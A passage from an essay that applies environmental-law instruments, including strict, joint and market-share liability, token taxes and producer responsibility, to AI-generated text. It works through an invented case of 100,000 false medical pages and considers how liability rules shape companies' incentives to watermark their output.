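The name suggests more than Hoel asked for. The Clean Air Act limits what factories may emit, but a watermark doesn't change the amount of synthetic text. It is more like the smell that gas companies add to natural gas, which helps people notice a leak but doesn't make the gas less explosive. Hoel's proposal also doesn't make anyone pay for damage. The EU has since adopted much of his proposal.

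Emily Bender's comparison with spills focuses more on who has to clean up. Her examples are a baby peacock that needed washing after an actual spill and the fake Jane Friedman books, which Friedman had to deal with herself. Hopke adds that the people responsible for information pollution are not the ones who bear its burdens, as is often the case with environmental damage.

Lawyers first developed the analogy for personal data. In *Glass House Effect*, Hirsch (2013) compared a victim of identity theft to a bird caught in an oil slick. In *Data Pollution*, the fullest treatment, Ben-Shahar (2018) argued that the misuse of personal data harms the public as well as the people whose data a company holds. When political groups used Facebook data to influence voters, for example, the result affected everyone. Lawsuits between individuals had failed to control industrial pollution, and Ben-Shahar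 expected them to fail with data for the same reasons, so he looked to the limits, taxes and penalties that environmental regulators use.

Recent papers apply similar reasoning to generated content. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats attention as the shared resource. In its economic model, people could be worse off even if AI companies settled every copyright dispute, because the volume of content makes good material harder to find. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts persuasive false content among the external costs of AI. It argues that competition will not remove this cost, because nearly all generative systems carry the same risk.

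### The instruments and their equivalents for text

Environmental law uses several instruments, and they differ in how much they depend on knowing where the pollution came from.

| Instrument | What someone would measure | Who would pay whom | Does it need a working watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter-pays principle | Depends on the rule that applies it | Whoever caused the damage pays to prevent and repair it | Depends on the rule |
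| Strict liability | One person's harm and the text that caused it | The provider or publisher pays the injured person | Yes, unless other records identify the source |
| Joint liability for clean-up | The cost of finding and correcting the text | Any contributor pays the whole bill, then recovers shares from the others | Yes, or other proof that each company contributed |
| Tax per unit | Tokens generated | Providers pay the state | No |
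| Producer responsibility | Tokens generated and the cost of checking them | Providers pay the people who check and filter text | Only to give discounts for recognisable text |
| Emission standards | Error rates or detection rates in tests | Nobody, except companies that break the rule and pay a fine | Only if the standard concerns marking |
| Impact statements | Expected effects before a release | The provider pays for its own study | No |

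The polluter-pays principle, which the OECD adopted in 1972 and the EU later wrote into its treaties, does not settle who the polluter is. For the article with the wrong painkiller dose, the polluter could be the AI company, the freelancer or the health website.

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness. A 2004 EU directive requires companies that carry out certain dangerous activities to pay for repairing the environmental damage they cause, even if they took every precaution, though it gives individuals no right to compensation. A similar rule for AI-generated text could list risky uses, such as medical instructions, and make the provider pay for injuries however carefully it tested its model.

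The US Superfund law of 1980 covers toxic waste sites that several companies may have used over decades. If there is no reasonable way to divide the damage, the government can demand the full cost of the clean-up from any one of them, even one that broke no law at the time. That company can then sue the others for their shares. Similarly, a regulator could pay to remove a content farm's pages and send the bill to any provider whose model generated some of the text.

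*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) proposes joint liability for injuries too, but only among companies and users who were negligent. The paper uses experiments with mock jurors to address the concern that jurors shift some of the blame from an AI system to its user. Suppose a jury assigns 70 percent of the blame to a bankrupt website and 30 percent to the AI company. If each pays only its own share, the injured reader gets 30 percent of the damages. Under joint liability, the company has to pay the full amount. The paper concludes that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just so the victim gets paid. It acknowledges that the rule could slow smaller developers.

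A tax on pollution should ideally equal the harm done by one more unit of it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a proposed "token tax" on generated tokens sold to users, but its purpose is to raise revenue and discourage wasteful use of AI, not to pay for false text. The right rate for text is hard to work out. *Non-Convex Supply Shock* represents the cost of congestion as

Φ(D) = β ln(1 + ηD)

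where D is the amount of AI content and β and η are positive constants. One more unit then adds a cost of βη/(1 + ηD), which shrinks as D grows. If η is 1, a unit added when D is 9 costs a tenth as much as one added when D is 0. The tax would have to be lowest when the web was fullest. This follows from the choice of a logarithm, and a different curve would give a different tax.

*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* proposes taxing only low-quality content, alongside provenance standards and new duties for platforms. In a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, the tax raised overall welfare by 0.8 percent and a combination of policies raised it by 2.3 percent. But the simulation represented the tax by increasing the platform's share of all revenue, which affects good and bad content alike. It therefore did not test whether an authority could tell the two apart,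 which is the hardest part of the proposal.

Under the EU's producer responsibility rules, companies that sell packaged goods pay towards collecting and recycling the waste, and they can pay less if their packaging is easy to recycle. This model suits synthetic content as Furze's *Digital Plastic* describes it: cheap, useful and persistent. Furze's own remedy, though, is to teach people to question such content. Providers of AI-generated text could pay into a fund for volunteers such as those at curl, and pay less if independent tests showed that detectors could easily recognise their output.

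Emission standards either set a limit or require the best available technology. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated text already resembles a technology requirement. A limit on errors might allow a chatbot to give at most one wrong dose in 10,000 test questions, which a regulator could check by questioning the chatbot. Requiring impact statements is a milder approach. A 1969 US law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, but not to choose the least harmful option. A similar rule might require an AI company to estimate how a new model would affect sites that rely on volunteers.

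Ben-Shahar doubts that tradable permits, another common instrument, would work for data. They succeeded against acid rain because a limited number of power plants emitted a well-known pollutant, whereas almost any company can collect data. The same difficulty applies to AI-generated text, which almost anyone can produce.

### Is there a measurable dose?

Providers can count their tokens exactly, but the count is a poor measure of harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, whereas the effect of a token depends on the text it appears in. A token in a shopping list does no harm, but the "8" in a wrong dose of paracetamol can cause liver failure.

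Regulators can use averages if the same kind of harm keeps recurring. For stolen personal data, Ben-Shahar suggests a fine for each person exposed, equal to the chance of identity theft multiplied by the average loss. Ben-Shahar cites estimates of a 14 to 30 percent chance and a loss of about $1,500, which would give a fine of $210 to $450 per person. A similar fine for false medical pages would require an estimate of how many readers act on them, which would be much harder to obtain. Studies of the web as a whole have also not yet shown that falsehoods increased with the share of AI text.

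Defenders of the analogy can reply that early environmental regulators also acted on uncertain measurements. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. Manufacturers objected that nobody had proved that lead from car exhausts had harmed anyone. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four, ruling that a significant risk of harm was enough to justify it. Surveys later showed that the lead in Americans' blood fell as the lead in petrol did.

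This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of damage before allowing any regulation, but it supports standards better than liability. The agency could measure the lead in every gallon without working out which refinery had harmed which child. A court that orders one company to compensate one reader has to decide whether that company harmed that reader.

### Can anyone trace the source?

Chemists can often match an oil slick to the ship that spilled it. The proportions of different compounds in oil depend on where the oil came from and how it was refined. The lightest compounds evaporate within days, so chemists rely on heavier ones, such as hopanes, that break down very slowly. They compare the slick with samples from the tanks of ships that were nearby.

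A watermark is much weaker evidence than the oil's chemical pattern. The pattern is present whether or not the shipowner wants it, and a ship's crew cannot remove the hopanes from an oil slick. Text carries a watermark only if the provider adds one, and an editor can erase it by rewording enough of the text.

American courts have dealt with untraceable producers before. From the 1940s until 1971, doctors gave pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and few of the daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's supreme court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each company had to pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved it could not have made the pills. Lior (2024),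 in *Holding AI Accountable*, considers this market-share liability alongside other existing doctrines that might apply to harm from AI.

Market-share liability suited DES because the companies made the drug to the same formula. A company with a tenth of the market had probably caused about a tenth of the harm. Language models differ much more. Suppose two companies answer equally many medical questions, but one model gets a dose wrong once in 1,000 answers and the other once in 100. The less accurate model causes 91 percent of the errors, yet each company would pay half the damages. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to apply market-share liability to lead paint in 1997, partly because the makers' pigments differed in toxicity. A court could correct for this by weighting each company's market share by its model's error rate, if someone had measured those rates reliably.

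A watermark too weak to identify a single page could also be useful across large collections of text. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, compare this with wastewater testing, which epidemiologists use to track how far a disease has spread in a town without identifying who has it. They want watermarks to measure how much synthetic text a platform or field contains, since such estimates can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in an accusation against one person. Dividing a bill among companies would also rely on such estimates.

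### Can anyone repair the damage?

Superfund pays for clean-ups, but Ben-Shahar points out that nobody can clean up leaked data, because copying it costs nothing. False text is easier to repair in one respect, because a website can correct a wrong drug dose and a search engine can stop listing the page, while a leaked medical record cannot become secret again.

Errors have to be corrected before they spread. Haber (2026) argues that existing rules deal with individual mistakes by professionals who use AI, but not with how those mistakes replicate through expert work. He proposes intervening in five stages: prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience. On this view, a duty to pay for quick corrections would be more useful than compensation years later, though a correction cannot undo the harm to a reader who has already taken the wrong dose.

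### Is synthetic text a waste product?

Probably the most important difference between synthetic text and factory smoke is that people want the text and pay AI companies for it. A car factory can use cleaner technology to reduce its smoke without making fewer cars, but an AI company that generates less text has less to sell.

Ben-Shahar faced the same objection about data and answered that environmental law can account for a pollutant's benefits, such as the insulation asbestos provides. He also contrasts privacy violations, which the law has to stop, with pollution, which it only has to price. But a price on every token would discourage an accurate translation as much as a fake remedy. Silbey and Hartzog avoid this problem by excluding useful automation from their definition of slop. AI-generated earthquake alerts take little effort and are sometimes wrong, but they leave people better informed.

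Pesticides are a closer comparison to synthetic text than smoke is. Farmers buy them to spread them, and they can do great harm in the wrong place. Regulators approve particular pesticides for particular crops, since a litre of one can be far more dangerous than a litre of another. The equivalent for text would be to regulate particular uses, such as medical instructions, rather than the total volume.

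### A case of 100,000 false medical pages

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules differ. A content farm publishes 100,000 pages of false medical advice, each 800 tokens long, and then vanishes with its earnings. It generated 45,000 pages with company A's model and 35,000 with company B's. It generated the other 20,000 on its own computers with model C, an open-weight model its developer had released for free. No page carries a watermark, and only the farm knows which model produced which page.

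The pages injure 200 readers, who lose an average of €20,000 each, or €4 million in total. Doctors and search engines spend another €1 million correcting and removing the advice.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Readers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Strict liability | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Strict and joint liability | €2.25 million | €1.75 million | €4 million |
| Market-share liability | €2.4 million | €1.2 million | €3.6 million |
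| Token tax with a compensation fund | €3.33 million | €1.67 million | €4 million |

In a negligence suit, a reader has to show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the court accepts that both A and B skipped an obvious safety test. The reader must still show that one company's model probably wrote the page. A is the most likely source, but the chance is only 45 percent, so the claim fails. All 200 claims fail for the same reason, although A's model caused about 90 of the injuries. If the farm had used A for 55 percent of the pages, every reader might have won against A, which would then have paid for 90 injuries it did not cause. However, courts are often reluctant to decide cases on such statistics alone.

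Strict liability removes the argument about the safety test but leaves the question of which model wrote the page. Ben-Shahar makes the same point about data leaks, where victims often cannot show which leak led to the theft of their identity.

If payment records show that the farm used both A and B, joint liability lets the readers collect the full €4 million from A, which then recovers part of it from B. If C's developer has no money, A and B also have to cover the €0.8 million of harm from C, a model that neither of them built.

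Suppose market-share liability applies, and A generates 60 percent of all synthetic text, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. A pays €2.4 million, which is €0.6 million more than the harm its model caused. C's €0.4 million goes unpaid, because A and B owe only their own shares. The court would also struggle to establish C's share, since download counts do not measure how much text people generate with a model.

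If A and B together sell 100 trillion tokens a year, a tax of 5 cents per million tokens raises €5 million, enough to cover both the injuries and the clean-up. The readers have to show that a false page injured them, but not whose model wrote it. The United States has a similar fund for oil spills, which draws on a tax on each barrel and can pay when nobody knows which ship was responsible.

But the tax would hardly affect the farm, which would pay an extra €3.20 on its 64 million tokens from A and B and nothing on its tokens from C. To match the damage, the tax would have to be €50 for each false page. Someone would first have to find those pages, and removing them would then be more useful than taxing them.

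### How liability affects the incentive to mark text

A and B owed nothing under either negligence or strict liability because nobody could trace the pages. If A had marked its text and the marks had survived, readers could have traced 45,000 pages to its model, and A might have owed €1.8 million. A company in A's position therefore has a financial reason to avoid marks that would prove its liability.

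The EU's marking duty removes only part of this incentive. A company could still choose the weakest watermark that complied with the law, restrict access to its detector and delete its logs quickly. Nemecek and colleagues argue that the market already discourages robust watermarks. Liability for traceable text would discourage them further.

One way to reverse the incentive to leave text untraceable is to make companies liable for doing so. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) proposes that courts treat an image generator as defective if it lets people create fake sexual images of real people easily, anonymously and untraceably. The users who make these images are hard to find and usually have no money, and US law shields the platforms that host them. A company could avoid liability by building in safeguards. Under a similar rule for text, leaving out a feasible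 watermark would be a ground for liability.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues do not go that far, and they think product liability may not cover even political deepfakes. They would also let victims claim the company's profits, which avoids measuring the harm. Such claims would achieve little against a text provider if courts counted only the profit from the harmful pages. If A charged €10 per million tokens, its revenue from the farm's 45,000 pages would be €360.

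Market-share liability could also reverse the incentive, with two changes. A company that marked its text would pay only for the harm traced to its own model. The companies that did not mark theirs would split the cost of all the remaining harm in proportion to their market shares. In the example, A would pay €1.8 million if it marked its text and €2.4 million if it did not, so it would choose to mark it.

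B's decision depends on A's. While nobody marks, B pays €1.2 million, less than the €1.4 million of harm from its own model, so it has no reason to start. Once A marks, B and C divide the remaining €2.2 million and B's share rises to €1.65 million, so B does better to mark as well. A rule like this rewards the more careful companies for marking first and then puts pressure on the others to follow.

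It also creates a new temptation. If the farm rewords A's pages, a weak watermark disappears, and A can deny having written them. A court could prevent this by estimating A's share of the whole collection. Suppose tests show that A's detector flags 17 percent of its own reworded pages and 1 percent of other pages. It would flag about 7,650 of A's pages and 550 of the others, or 8.2 percent of the total. The formula that researchers use to estimate the synthetic share of the web then gives

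(0.082 − 0.01) / (0.17 − 0.01) = 0.45

which is A's true share. A detector that misses most of the pages can still divide the bill correctly.

The calculation requires the detection rate for text reworded in the same way. If A persuaded the court that its detector finds 34 percent of such pages, the estimate would fall to 22 percent and A would save more than €0.9 million. Someone independent of A would therefore have to run the tests. The court would also have to guard against forged marks, which would make A pay for text that its model never generated.

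Small companies might be unable to pay even their fair share. For data leaks, Ben-Shahar proposes compulsory insurance, which ensures that victims get paid and gives insurers a reason to inspect their customers' precautions. An insurer could charge an AI company less if its model made few medical errors and its watermark did well in independent tests.

None of this would apply to model C. As liability made A and B more expensive or more restrictive, some users would switch to open-weight models, and the untraceable share of the harm would grow. A rule could cover companies that run such models for paying customers, but not a farm that runs one on its own computers. In the example, a fund would have to cover C's €0.8 million. If A and B financed it through a token tax, their customers would pay for damage done by people who avoided both the tax and the watermark.
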